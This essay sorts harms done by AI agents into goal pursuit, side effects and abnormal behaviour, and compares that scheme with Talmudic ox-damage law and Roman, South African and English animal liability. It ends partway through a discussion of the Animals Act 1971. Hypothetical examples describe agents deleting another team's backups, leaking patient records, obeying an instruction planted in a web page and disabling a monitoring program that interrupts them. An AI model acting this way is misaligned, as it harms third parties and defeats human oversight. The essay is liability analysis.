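# Sorting AI harms by source: goal pursuit, side effects of normal operation, and abnormal behaviour

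## The three sources of harm and the terms needed to discuss them

AI agents are programs, most of them now running on large language models, that plan a task and carry it out using tools such as browsers, databases and command lines. They sometimes do damage that nobody asked for. This damage can be classified by its source in the agent's behaviour. It may have helped the agent pursue its goal, it may have been a side effect of the agent's normal operation, or the agent may have behaved abnormally. Lawyers have long drawn similar distinctions for animals. It is much less settled whether these distinctions suit AI systems, and whether who pays for the damage should depend on them.

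Suppose a firm tells an agent to cut storage costs. The agent might delete another team's backups to free space. It might instead scan the disks so often that a shared database slows down for everyone. Or, after months of uneventful work, it might delete a small folder of contracts unrelated to the task.

The lost backups are a *goal-pursuit harm*, meaning harm that serves the system's goal. The test is whether the system would have had less reason to act if the act had not caused the harm. If the backups had survived, the deletion would have freed no space and been pointless. The slow database is a *side-effect harm*, meaning harm that results from the system's normal operation but does not serve its goal. The agent would have had just as much reason to scan if scanning had not slowed the database. The wiped folder is an *abnormal harm* because it comes from behaviour that departs from a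 stated baseline of how the system normally acts.

The test for abnormality is different because it compares an act with past or expected conduct, regardless of the agent's goal. A single act can therefore have two labels. For example, if an agent that had never touched another team's files deleted their backups one day to save money, the deletion would both serve its goal and be abnormal. Anyone who wants to attach legal consequences to the labels will need a rule for such cases.

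### Terms

To sort harms by source, "goal" need only mean whatever result a system's steps are working towards. This leaves open whether the system wants that result in any richer way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another considered an agent working through a checklist it had written for itself as part of a larger human project, and still called the subtask an AI goal, which is the sense used here.

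An *instrumental goal* is a goal that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The storage agent's final goal is a lower storage bill, which is harmless in itself. Freeing disk space is an instrumental goal for the agent, and so would be getting deletion rights on another team's drive. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) points out that instrumental goals can be harmful even when the final goal is not.

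*Misalignment* means that a system pursues ends or acts in ways that its developers and users did not want, as distinct from lacking the ability to do the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which requires that the system knowingly cause harm against its developers' intent. "Knowingly" here covers any factor that the system could in principle predict, including ones it cannot put into words. Harm that the system did not know about in this sense, and that the user did not intend, is a mistake. The slow database is a side effect in either case, but under this definition it is misalignment if the model holds the information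 that its scanning overloads the server, and a mistake if the model had no way of knowing that anyone shared the disks.

A *baseline* is the standard of normal behaviour used to judge whether an act is abnormal. It might be the system's design, its test record or the behaviour of similar systems, and these can give different results. For example, if something in the contracts folder's file names would have caused most agents of the same make to wipe it too, the act is abnormal compared with this agent's own clean record but typical of agents of its make.

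The remaining terms come from tort law, the part of private law that makes people pay for harm they do to others outside a contract. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules binding AI developers before anything goes wrong are weak, and that tort law will largely govern the most advanced systems until that changes. *Negligence* is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. *Strict liability* is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. To win a negligence claim, the team that lost its backups would have to show, for example, that no sensible firm would have given the agent deletion rights on that drive. Under strict liability, the team would only have to show that the agent deleted the backups. The *keeper* is the person the law holds responsible for an animal, and by analogy for an AI system.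 *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests treating an agent's user as its keeper.

### What a sorting is for

People sort failures to explain them, to choose a remedy, or to decide who is responsible. These are separate purposes, and people can easily switch between them without noticing.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies the harm that agents do for well-meaning operators mostly by its cause, which may be the agent's handling of its goal, the operator's set-up, or something the agent met in its environment. For example, a customer-retention agent finds that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates into harassment. A misconfigured price monitor overwhelms another company's service with requests. A browsing agent follows an instruction planted in a web page and starts leaking data. These examples happen to match goal pursuit, side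 effects and abnormal behaviour, but the two classifications need not match, since a misconfigured price monitor could also behave bizarrely. Whether the leak counts as abnormal also depends on the baseline for comparison, since other agents might obey the same planted text.

The DeepMind paper groups risks that call for similar countermeasures into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (slow harms that no person or AI intends), and notes that the groups are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For mistakes, it recommends more capable systems, automatic checks on an action before it takes effect, and deployment in stages. For misalignment, it recommends an overseer who can access whatever the system knew when it acted. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) makes a related distinction when testing agents that operate computers. Under its grading rule, the evaluator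 examines the agent's written reasoning to separate harm the agent planned from harm caused by an error in pursuing a benign goal. This is meant to identify failures that better capabilities alone will not fix.

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) is concerned with responsibility and divides AI risks into alignment failures, capability failures and misuse. The division matters in court because liability often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Lior argues that misuse fits existing law on intentional wrongs and negligence, and that the damage from a malfunction is usually foreseeable. Alignment failures are harder because hardly anyone can foresee which failure will occur, even though everyone can foresee that some failure will. Lior wants courts to ask only whether some failure was foreseeable, since otherwise companies and users could cite the alignment problem itself as a reason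 why nobody is liable. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* instead separates harms that trace back to human design, such as a flaw in the code, from harms that come from an AI's individual judgment. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, also starts from accountability, sorting risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately.

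A sorting can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Distinguishing the wiped folder from the deleted backups helps an engineer, who will look for a bug in one case and at the wording of the instruction in the other. It helps less with the remedy, since confining the agent's deletion rights to its own directories would have prevented both losses. It may not matter at all to the people whose files are gone. So even if the three sources explain failures very well, we need a further argument to show that they should decide who pays.

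### Other ways of sorting AI harms

Many schemes classify harms by the damage done and ignore the source. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) lists nine types of harm and deliberately leaves out causes, so that a wide range of people can use it for any technology. It would presumably class the backups and the contracts folder together as lost data. Sorting by victim would group all three storage harms together, because each affects colleagues at the same firm. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) relate the two kinds of scheme by placing sources of risk before harms in the causal chain. One source can therefore lead to many types of damage, and one type of damage can have many sources.

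*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, records whether a harm first arose in the system's own behaviour, in people's dealings with it, or in something wider such as a labour market. A separate code records whether the harm came from the use the provider intended or from misuse, and coders must judge this "on the use that led to the harm, not on whether the system worked". Coders would probably classify all three storage harms the same way, as arising in the system's own behaviour during intended use.

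The best-known causal scheme belongs to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers extracted from existing classifications. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system caused it), intent, and timing (whether it arose before or after deployment). Each variable also has an "other" value for unclear cases. The collection had reached 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026, when Slattery, Saeri and colleagues published *The AI risk repository* (2026) in a journal.

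In the storage example, the entity is always the AI and the timing is always after deployment, so only intent can distinguish the three harms. The repository calls a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. The deleted backups are therefore intentional and the wiped folder is unintentional. The slow database could be either. It is intentional if the slowdown was an expected result of the scanning, even though it was no use to the agent, and unintentional if it came as a surprise. The repository classifies outcomes by whether they were expected, while the distinction between goal pursuit and side effects depends on whether they were useful to the agent. Intent is also often unclear in the source documents. In an earlier edition with 1,612 risks, 31% of the coded risks were classed as "other" because the original document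 did not specify intent clearly or allowed for both readings. That figure covers risks as documents describe them, and real incidents are difficult to code for other reasons.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, deal more directly with the behaviour of agents. They separate misuse, malfunction and misalignment by asking whether the input was benign and whether the system was working reliably. A case counts as misalignment proper when both answers are yes, and they found such misalignment to be common across the 21 language-model agents they tested. In one scenario, a hospital assistant is summarising patient records while an ambulance is on its way and the staff are in a hurry. It sends the records to an outside server to get through them faster. Chen and colleagues count this as intentional, but it looks more like a side effect under the test of imagining the act without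 the harm. The assistant's goal was speed, and it would have had just as much reason to use the server if the records had stayed private there.

No published work seems to sort AI harms into goal pursuit, side effects and abnormal behaviour. The scheme combines ideas from animal law and AI research. Machine ethics already distinguishes means from side effects. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) lists a principle, which it credits to Lindner and colleagues, that permits harm as a side effect but forbids it as a means to a goal. The closest match to the whole scheme is Jewish Vues' *AI and Bava Kamma*, an essay on rabbinic law. It lists the Talmud's three kinds of ox damage, goring, eating and trampling, which correspond roughly to abnormal behaviour, goal pursuit and side effects. The essay discusses whether AI as a whole belongs with the ox, the pit, the fire or the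 human servant, but does not apply the three kinds of ox damage to AI one by one.

### Why animals

Animals act by themselves, they have tendencies that people can learn, and nobody can sue them. Most other candidates for comparison lack at least one of these features. For example, a hammer doesn't act by itself, and people can sue an employee.

The strongest similarity between animals and AI systems is that neither can be sued. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), the law conventionally denies animals legal agency on the ground that they cannot bear duties, deliberate or pursue a claim, although the formal concept of legal personhood does not exclude them and some jurisdictions grant them a qualified standing. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly describes AI systems as mere property under current law, without rights or duties and so without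 direct liability. Lior notes that they also have "no pockets from which to pay".

The Jewish Vues essay compares AI to an ox because both act independently. For example, an agent told to move money between a user's own accounts might also take money from other people's accounts. The essay gives equal weight to the comparison with a human servant. The Talmud exempts a master from paying for a servant's damage, since a servant with a grudge could otherwise ruin him. If AI resembles the servant closely enough, its owner might owe nothing. A companion piece, Jewish Vues' *AI, Golem and Frankenstein’s Monster*, rejects the animal comparison for chatbots because they have no body, do not move and lack biological life. It considers them closer to inanimate objects, but still concludes that owners should pay when the damage is typical and foreseeable, which is close to asking what the chatbot tends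 to do.

The comparison between AI agents and dogs is weakest when it relies on known tendencies. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) uses dog owners to illustrate how the law handles predictable harm. An owner should know that a dog can bite and how to prevent it, and so is understandably liable when it does. An AI agent may have no comparable tendency for its user to know about. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* observes that if misalignment is random and sporadic, a user can hardly tell in advance that a particular agent is dangerous.

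The origin of the goal also differs. An ox enters a neighbour's field because of its own appetite, while the firm gave the storage agent its goal in a typed instruction. When such an agent does harm in pursuit of its goal, the tendency comes partly from its keeper's instruction.

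## Goring, eating and trampling: the three kinds of ox damage in Talmudic law

The Talmud is the main collection of early rabbinic law. Its core is the Mishna, a legal code from about 200 CE, and the rest is the Gemara, in which later rabbis argue over the code line by line. Bava Kamma, the part of the Babylonian Talmud on damage to people and property, opens with four main causes of damage. *Babylonian Talmud*, an older English translation, calls them the ox, the pit, the "spoliator" and the fire. The text describes all four as prone to do damage and makes somebody responsible for guarding each of them. Strauch Schick's *Bava Kamma*, a historical essay, treats this wording as a sign that liability depends on fault, since people ought to watch things that are likely to do damage. Other passages come closer to strict liability, including one that makes people pay for whatever they break in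 their sleep.

An ox can do damage in three ways, which the rabbis called horn, tooth and foot. English translators usually call them goring, eating and trampling. What the owner pays depends on the category, where the damage happened and, for goring, the ox's record of goring.

### From the verses to the categories

The law comes from two passages in Exodus. The first covers an ox that gores a man or a woman (21:28) or hurts another man's ox (21:35). If an ox with no history of goring kills another man's ox, the two owners sell the live animal and divide the money. If the ox was already known to gore, its owner bears the whole loss (21:36). The second passage covers a man who lets his animal loose and it feeds in someone else's field. He pays from the best of his own field and vineyard (22:4).

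The rabbis found both eating and trampling in the verse about grazing. As Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma Daf 2b* explains, they took "consumed" to mean eating and "sends forth" to mean trampling, because Isaiah speaks of sending forth the feet of the ox and the donkey. To show that the verb for goring refers to horns, they cited a man in the Book of Kings who made himself horns of iron. They added a second verse, about a bull's own horns. Without it, someone might have thought that the lower payment for a first goring applied only to damage done with a detached horn, and that any ox using the horns on its head counted as forewarned from the start. So the rabbis were already asking whether people should expect an ordinary ox to gore, a question they later disagreed about.

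Each category also includes similar acts. Goring includes pushing, biting, kicking, and crouching on things in order to break them. The body part an ox uses does not determine the category. The Gemara explains that biting is not classed as eating because an ox enjoys eating but gets no pleasure from biting, and kicking is not classed as trampling because oxen often break things by walking on them but seldom by kicking them. Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher, gives more examples in *Damages to Property*, a part of his law code. If an ox damages a wall by scratching itself against it, or spoils fruit by rolling on it for pleasure, the damage counts as eating because the ox acted for its own benefit. If a donkey's load knocks something over as the donkey walks, the damage counts as trampling.

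The Gemara later compares the categories directly, at page 4a. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 4*, a translation with notes from a Talmud-study organisation, an animal that gores intends the damage and gets no pleasure from it. Eating gives the animal pleasure, but it does not intend the damage. Trampling, like goring, gives no pleasure, and is distinguished by being commonplace.

These marks concern what the animal was trying to do, what it gained, and how often such damage happens. An act can easily meet the test for one category and fail another test that usually goes with it. For example, an animal might intend a kind of damage that it does all the time.

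### What the owner pays

On the victim's land, the ox's owner pays in full for eating and trampling. If he has no cash, the payment comes from his best property. In a public place he pays nothing, because the animal is allowed to be there and animals normally eat and break things as they go along. But if the animal ate something, he pays for the benefit he received, which may be much less than the food was worth. An ox that eats expensive spices in the street may save its owner only the price of some hay.

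Goring follows different rules. The owner of an innocuous ox pays half the loss, and the money can come only from the ox itself. Maimonides gives the example of an ox worth 20 that kills an ox worth 200 and leaves a carcass worth 100. Half the loss is 50, but the owner can hand over the ox instead, so the victim gets 20. Once an ox is forewarned, normally after three gorings with a warning each time, its owner pays in full from his best property. Both rules apply equally in a public place and on the victim's land.

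The table applies each rule to a loss of 400 caused by an ox worth 100. It assumes that an ox eating in a public place saves its owner 10 in fodder.

| Kind of damage | Place | Rule | Owner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | Victim's land | Full damages | 400 |
| Eating | Public place | Value of the benefit only | 10 |
| Trampling | Victim's land | Full damages | 400 |
| Trampling | Public place | Nothing | 0 |
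| Goring by an innocuous ox | Either | Half damages, up to the value of the ox | 100 |
| Goring by a forewarned ox | Either | Full damages | 400 |
| Pebbles kicked up while walking | Victim's land | Half damages, from the owner's best property | 200 |
| Pebbles kicked up while walking | Public place | Nothing | 0 |

If the damage happened on the owner's own land, he would owe nothing in any of these cases, because he can tell the victim that it would not have happened if the victim had stayed away.

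No category of damage is always the most expensive for the owner. On the victim's land, he pays 100 for a first goring, a quarter of what he pays for ordinary grazing. In the street, he still pays 100 for the goring but only 10 for the grazing. Rabbi Tarfon wanted full damages for goring on the victim's land even when the ox was innocuous, but the majority kept to half, according to the text on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts.

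The rabbis also disagreed about the boundary between public and private. Under the Mishna, an owner pays for the damage itself if his animal eats food lying at the side of a public road. According to *Reshut Ha-rabim (Part 2)*, a lecture from the Israeli religious college Yeshivat Har Etzion, Rav thought the owner was liable even if the animal only turned its head to snatch the food, while Shmuel thought it had to leave the road and walk to the side. The lecture suggests that Rav based the public exemption on how routine the behaviour is, so even a turn of the head could fall outside the exemption.

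### Pebbles

A walking ox may flick up a stone that breaks a jar some distance away. Exodus doesn't cover this case, and the rabbis relied on an oral tradition that the owner pays half, as the Sefaria text of page 3b explains. They still classed the damage with trampling, so the owner pays nothing if it happens in a public place. Where he does pay, the money comes from his best property, even if he owes more than the ox is worth. Rava was unsure whether the money could instead come only from the ox. If so, the 200 in the table would fall to 100.

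The same rule covers other indirect damage. If an ox steps on a jar and a flying shard breaks a second jar, the owner pays in full for the first jar and half for the second. Sumakhos disagreed with the majority and required full payment for damage from pebbles too.

An owner may therefore pay only half the damages for two unrelated reasons. The animal may have acted out of character, as in goring, or it may never have touched the thing that broke, as with pebbles. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 19*, Rav Ashi asks whether the two reductions multiply, so that an owner whose ox sends a stone flying in an unusual way, such as by kicking, pays only a quarter. On a loss of 400, that would be 100 instead of 200. The Gemara leaves the question unresolved.

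### Does intent or abnormality define goring?

The Gemara defines goring at page 2b by the animal's intent to do damage, but at page 15b it seems to use another definition. Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma Daf 15b* describes a dog that ate some lambs and a cat that ate a chicken. The rabbis treated both cases as goring and charged half damages, even though the animals ate for their own benefit, as in cases of eating. Their reason was that dogs and cats do not usually eat animals of that size. Smaller prey would have counted as eating, with full damages.

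Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Definition of "Keren" (Goring)* sets out this contradiction and several ways of dealing with it. Rashi, the standard medieval commentator, used both definitions. On page 2b he stressed the ox's intent, and on page 15b he classed the dog's damage as goring only because dogs do not behave that way.

#### Rav Pappa and Rav Huna

The contradiction relates to an argument about why the owner of an innocuous ox pays half. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 15*, Rav Pappa, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, regards the payment as compensation. He thinks ordinary oxen cannot be trusted not to gore, so their owners should guard them. The owner would owe the full amount, but the Torah halves it as a mercy to him because he had not yet been warned.

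Rav Huna son of Rav Yehoshua regards the payment as a fine. He thinks ordinary oxen are safe by nature, so an owner has no reason to guard against goring and should not have to pay for it. The Torah fines him anyway to make him look after his ox.

In the example above, Rav Pappa would start with a debt of 400 and reduce it, while Rav Huna would start with no debt and add a fine. Both would end up at 100, but they disagree about whether people should expect an ordinary ox to gore.

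The Gemara sides with Rav Huna, even though it has just called an argument against him conclusive, and then explains why that argument fails. Under this ruling, Babylonian courts would not collect the half payment for the lambs, because only judges ordained in the Land of Israel could impose fines. But if the victim seized some of the dog owner's property, he could keep it as payment. He could also demand a hearing in the Land of Israel. Meanwhile, the court would excommunicate the dog's owner until he removed the danger. And since nobody had to pay a fine because of his own confession, an owner who came forward and admitted that his innocuous ox had gored would owe nothing.

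#### Rabbenu Tam

Rabbenu Tam, a twelfth-century French scholar, connected this argument with another on page 5b, about whether an owner's liability for goring is more or less obvious than his liability for eating and trampling. He thought Rav Pappa found it more obvious, because oxen commonly gore and do so on purpose, while Rav Huna found it less obvious, because an owner cannot anticipate goring.

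Yeshivat Har Etzion uses this to resolve the contradiction. On its reading, the passage at 2b follows Rav Pappa, who considers goring normal for an ox, so goring must be defined by intent rather than abnormality. The passage at 15b follows Rav Huna, who counts any abnormal damage as goring, even if the animal was only hungry. Since the Gemara accepts Rav Huna's view, abnormality would be the correct definition.

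According to Tosafot, the medieval commentary printed beside the Talmud, the dog's owner pays nothing under Rav Pappa's view, because if the verses on goring are about something oxen normally do, no verse makes an owner pay for abnormal behaviour. Under Rav Huna's view, the owner pays half.

A snake is the opposite case. The Mishna lists it with the wolf, the lion, the bear and other animals that count as forewarned from the outset. Tosafot class its bite as trampling. The snake intends to do damage, but the bite is not goring because biting is normal for a snake, and it is not eating because the snake gets no pleasure from it. It seems strange to put a snakebite in the same category as a pot broken underfoot, and it means that the snake's owner pays nothing if it bites in the street.

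#### The Riva

The Riva, an early German commentator, disagreed about the dog. He thought its owner would have to pay even under Rav Pappa's view. On his reading, Rav Pappa also considered goring unusual, but not unusual enough for the payment to be a fine.

The Riva's account of goring comes from his comments on a case at page 19b, in which an animal swings its sexual organ and breaks something. The Gemara leaves open whether this resembles goring, because an impulse overcame the animal, or differs from it, because the animal did not mean to do damage. The Riva was puzzled that intent mattered, since the act should count as trampling if it is normal behaviour and as goring if it is abnormal. Intent had made no difference when a chicken pushed its head into a glass vessel and broke it. The owner paid half the damages simply because the act was abnormal.

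He concluded that, in the Gemara, the swinging counts as normal for an animal under a physical impulse. It could then resemble goring by a forewarned ox, which is also normal for that ox and for which the owner pays full damages. The doubt arises because the animal did not intend any damage.

Yeshivat Har Etzion infers from this that the Riva separated two questions. The animal's intent to harm decides whether an act is goring, and so whether the owner pays for damage in a public place. Abnormality decides whether he pays half or in full. On this reading, a snakebite is goring because the snake intends harm, so the owner pays even in a public place, and he pays in full because biting is normal for snakes. The dog that eats a sheep has not gored, because it wanted food, but its owner pays only half because eating a sheep is abnormal for a dog.

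#### Maimonides

Maimonides never says which definition he prefers, but his wording is close to the Riva's position. He makes the amount the owner owes depend on whether the animal did something normal for its species. For damage in public places, he goes back to the categories, exempting eating and trampling but not goring, pushing, crouching, kicking or biting.

Ordinary tail-swishing is trampling. One rabbi, discussing it, asked whether an owner was supposed to walk along holding his animal's tail. Maimonides is unsure about the swinging organ and about an animal that swishes its tail much more than usual. If either causes damage in a public place, he rules that the owner does not have to pay, but that a victim who has already seized some of the owner's property may keep half the value of the damage.

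Yeshivat Har Etzion also concludes that Maimonides probably took it for granted that these acts were abnormal, so that the owner owed half the damages, and was unsure only about the exemption for damage in public places. If he had been unsure whether the acts were normal, he should also have discussed a victim who suffered the damage on his own land and seized the full amount, but he does not.

Maimonides' position on the dog in the street is unclear. The dog was eating, which suggests that its owner is exempt. But Maimonides justifies the exemption by saying that animals normally walk and eat in public places, and this dog did not eat normally.

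### Intent and abnormality are separate variables

The examples cover all four combinations of intent and abnormality. The table shows how each act would be classified if goring were defined by abnormality, as in the resolution based on Rabbenu Tam, or by intent, as in the Riva's view.

| | Normal for the animal | Abnormal for the animal |
|---|---|---|
| **Intends damage** | A snake bites: trampling if abnormality defines goring, goring if intent does | An innocuous ox gores: goring on both definitions |
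| **Does not intend damage** | An ox eats hay or breaks a jar underfoot: eating or trampling on both definitions | A dog eats a sheep: goring if abnormality defines it, eating at half damages if intent does |

The choice of definition changes what the owners of the snake and the dog pay, but neither definition is consistently harsher. Suppose each animal does damage of 400 in a public place and is worth 100. If abnormality defines goring, the snake's owner pays nothing and the dog's owner pays 100. If intent defines it, the snake's owner pays 400, while the dog's owner pays only for the benefit, which would be 10 if the meal saved him that much in dog food.

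A forewarned ox is a problem for the definition of goring as abnormal behaviour. The Gemara remarks at 4a that once an ox has gored repeatedly, goring is its typical behaviour. If goring had to be abnormal, this ox's attacks would count as trampling and its owner would owe nothing for damage in the street, yet the owner pays in full there. We can keep the definition by using two baselines. The attack is abnormal compared with the behaviour of other oxen, so it counts as goring, but it is expected given this ox's own record, so the owner pays in full.

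A disadvantage of intent is that people have to guess at it. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 16*, Shmuel rules on a lion that kills another animal in a public place. If the lion clawed its prey and ate it, the owner is exempt, because that is how lions eat. If it first tore the prey apart with its teeth, he has to pay, because lions don't normally kill that way for an immediate meal. Another text seems to treat tearing and eating as normal. Someone suggests that the lion in that text killed the prey to store it, which lions do by tearing, then changed its mind and ate it. The objection is, "How can we know what the animal's initial intentions were?" The Gemara drops the suggestion.

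Abnormality is easier to observe, but whether an act counts as abnormal depends on how closely one looks. Shmuel's lion was eating prey, which is normal, but its owner was liable because the way it killed was abnormal. Small details of the situation can matter too. A rooster that puts its head into a glass vessel is behaving normally if there are seeds inside, but oddly if the vessel is empty.

The definitions also reflect different reasons for making owners pay. Yeshivat Har Etzion connects abnormality with negligence. An owner should take precautions against what his animal normally does, and he has a better excuse when it does something unexpected. If intent matters instead, the owner pays because his property committed an act of destruction, whether or not he was careless. Goring is therefore the weakest case for liability if the reason is negligence, and the strongest if it is intent.

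### Mapping the ox onto AI systems

Eating corresponds to goal-pursuit harm, because the ox eats hay to feed itself and cannot do so without destroying the hay. Trampling corresponds to side-effect harm, because the ox would have walked the same way even if the jar in its path had been unbreakable. Goring corresponds to abnormal harm, but only if abnormality is what defines goring.

On this mapping, when the agent told to cut storage costs harmed the other team's backups, that was eating. Its harm to the shared database was trampling, and its harm to the contracts folder was goring. The pebbles rule would also have a counterpart if the slow database made a payroll program fail, with the database as the first jar and the payroll program as the jar that the shard hit.

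The public exemption is harder to apply to a computer network, where it is not obvious what counts as a public place. The rabbis' rules for shared courtyards are more helpful. In the discussion on Sefaria, two partners own a courtyard. If both may keep produce and oxen there, neither has to pay when his ox eats or tramples the other's produce. If both may keep produce but neither may bring in an ox, the owner of the ox pays. A server on which every team may run agents resembles the courtyard open to oxen, so the firm would owe nothing for the slow database. A drive meant only for storing files resembles the courtyard closed to them, so the firm would have to pay for the backups. Liability in these cases depends on what each party had permission to bring in, not on whether the agent was pursuing its goal.

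The ox rules give little support for charging different amounts for goal-pursuit and side-effect harm. The owner pays the same for eating and trampling on the victim's land. In a public place, the only difference is that the owner pays for the benefit if the animal ate. The categories may still rest on different reasons. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Bava Kamma* says that the owner is liable for trampling because of the damage, for goring because of both the damage and the intent behind it, and for eating because the animal gained something. In the storage agent's case, the last reason would support making the firm hand over whatever it saved on storage, even where it did not have to pay for the lost backups. The savings could be far less than the backups were worth.

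The mapping also fails because the rabbis treated eating as normal. Everyone knows that cattle eat crops, so an owner pays in full the first time it happens. People may not know what to expect from an AI agent in the same way. An agent that deletes another team's backups for the first time is more like the dog that ate a sheep than an ox in a hayfield, because it is serving its goal but behaving abnormally compared with its own record.

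The dispute about the dog therefore suggests two rules for harm that is both goal-pursuing and abnormal. If abnormality defines goring, the harm is classed as abnormal, and the backups would be treated just like the contracts folder. The Riva would use each label to answer a different question. The deletion would still count as goal-pursuit harm in deciding whether the firm was liable in a shared space, and its abnormality would reduce the damages. His approach keeps more information about what happened, but courts must establish both what the agent was trying to do and what it normally does.

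Harm intended for its own sake fits even less well. The rabbis separated goring from eating because an ox that gores out of aggression gains nothing except the damage. The AI categories do not make this separation. When a user tells an agent to destroy a competitor's records, the harm would count as goring if intent defined goring. Under the AI categories it is goal-pursuit harm, in the same group as deleting backups to save money, because the destruction is the agent's goal.

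An agent can also do damage deliberately as a step towards something else. Suppose it disables a monitoring program because the program keeps interrupting its work. It intends the damage and benefits from it, so it fits neither goring, which at 4a involves intent without pleasure, nor eating, which involves pleasure but no intent.

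## Acting normally or against its kind: Roman, English, American and German animal law

Under the majority view in the Talmud, an owner paid less when his ox did something out of character. Other legal systems also compare an animal's behaviour with what is normal for its kind, but they draw different conclusions. A Roman owner had to pay only if his animal had behaved worse than is normal for its kind. An English keeper can be strictly liable for a horse that did what frightened horses normally do. A German keeper is usually liable if the animal acted on its own, in the unpredictable way that animals do.

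### Roman and South African law

Roman law gave the victims of domestic animals a claim called the *actio de pauperie*, dating back to the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written code. The owner could either pay for the damage or hand over the animal, which limited his loss to the animal's value, much like the Talmudic rule for an innocuous ox. South African courts still hear the claim, although the option of handing over the animal has fallen out of use.

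*Van Meyeren v Cloete*, decided by South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal in 2020, is a modern example. Gerald Cloete, a gardener and refuse collector, was walking down a street in Port Elizabeth when three dogs, part pit bull terrier, attacked him from behind. He lost his left arm. The dogs' owner, Christiaan van Meyeren, said that he had left them behind a locked gate and that an intruder must have broken the padlocks. Judge Wallis found this hard to believe, but ruled against van Meyeren even on the assumption that it was true.

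The owner is liable if the animal acted *contra naturam sui generis*, against the nature of its kind. Wallis takes the test from a 1930 judgment, which describes an animal that does damage from "inward excitement" or vice, and so does not behave like "a well-behaved animal of the kind". The owner is not liable under this action if they prove that the animal acted out of fear, pain or provocation, and that any other animal would have done the same.

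"Nature" here refers to the human-like self-restraint that domestic animals are expected to show, rather than to what dogs or horses usually do. Wallis admits that the test therefore contains "an element of anthropomorphism". The 1930 judgment required something in the animal's conduct equivalent to human fault. P. M. A. Hunt, a legal writer whom Wallis quotes, remarked that the standard is far more refined than the species' literal natural behaviour.

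The baseline is therefore an ideal of good behaviour, and neither the animal's record nor the average for its breed can lower it. Van Meyeren's dogs seem to have been vicious by nature, but their attack still did not count as normal. For an AI agent, the equivalent baseline would be how a well-behaved agent acts, even if no agent on the market behaves that well.

An owner has two other defences. The first applies when the victim had no right to be there, as when a watchdog bites a burglar. The second applies when someone else was in charge of the animal and was careless. In *Lever v Purdy* (1993), a house-sitter invited a man round to adjust a television and forgot to lock up the owner's vicious dog. The owner, who was overseas, did not have to pay. Van Meyeren wanted the court to extend this defence to carelessness by anybody, including his supposed intruder. The court refused because the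 intruder had never taken charge of the dogs or done anything to them, and opening the gate had only given them a wider opportunity to attack.

Wallis also explains why owners should pay at all. People choose to keep animals for company and protection, so when an animal hurts an innocent person, its owner should bear the loss. The owner can probably also insure against that loss, whereas a house-sitter may have no money.

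This reason would justify a broader rule than the one the court applies. A person trampled by a terrified horse is as innocent as Cloete was, and the horse's owner chose just as freely to keep it. If that choice were all that mattered, fear would be no defence. The defence makes sense only if liability requires the animal itself to have done something wrong.

Grazing did not fit this idea, because a cow that eats grass is not being vicious. Roman law covered it with a separate claim, the *actio de pastu*, against the owner of animals that fed on someone else's land. The Romans therefore distinguished damage caused by misbehaviour from damage caused by feeding, roughly as the rabbis distinguished goring from eating.

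### Scienter

Under the *scienter* rule in English common law, the keeper of a domestic animal was strictly liable only if he knew that it had a vicious tendency and it then did the kind of harm he should have expected. People sometimes call this the "one free bite" rule, because an owner may not know that his dog bites until it has bitten someone.

The courts presumed that the keeper of a wild animal knew it was dangerous, and he could not prove otherwise. Mulheron's textbook chapter *Liability for animals* (2016) gives the example of a camel that crushed a visitor's hand at a zoo in Regent's Park while he was feeding it apples. Experts testified that camels are domestic animals everywhere in the world, so the presumption did not apply. The zoo did not know that this camel was dangerous, so it was not liable under this rule. The knowledge did not have to be the keeper's own. In one case,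 a father was liable because his nine-year-old daughter knew what the animal was like.

Under a separate rule, an owner whose cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land was strictly liable for the damage, even if the cattle had never strayed before.

### The Animals Act 1971

Parliament replaced these rules with the *Animals Act 1971*, which was meant to simplify them. Section 2(1) covers dangerous species. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. A tiger's keeper is liable even if he took every precaution and believed the tiger was harmless. Mulheron found no case brought under this subsection.

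Almost all the litigation concerns section 2(2), which covers every other species, including dogs, horses and cows. The victim must prove three things, labelled (a), (b) and (c) in the Act.

Under requirement (a), the damage must either be of a kind that this animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or be likely to be severe if the animal did cause it. Courts read "likely" as "reasonably to be expected". When a Great Dane bounded up to a runner and knocked him down a slope, the damage did not meet the first alternative because the dog had never run into anyone before. The second alternative is usually easier to meet, at least for big animals. A horse may be very unlikely to hit a car, but if it does, people will probably be badly hurt.

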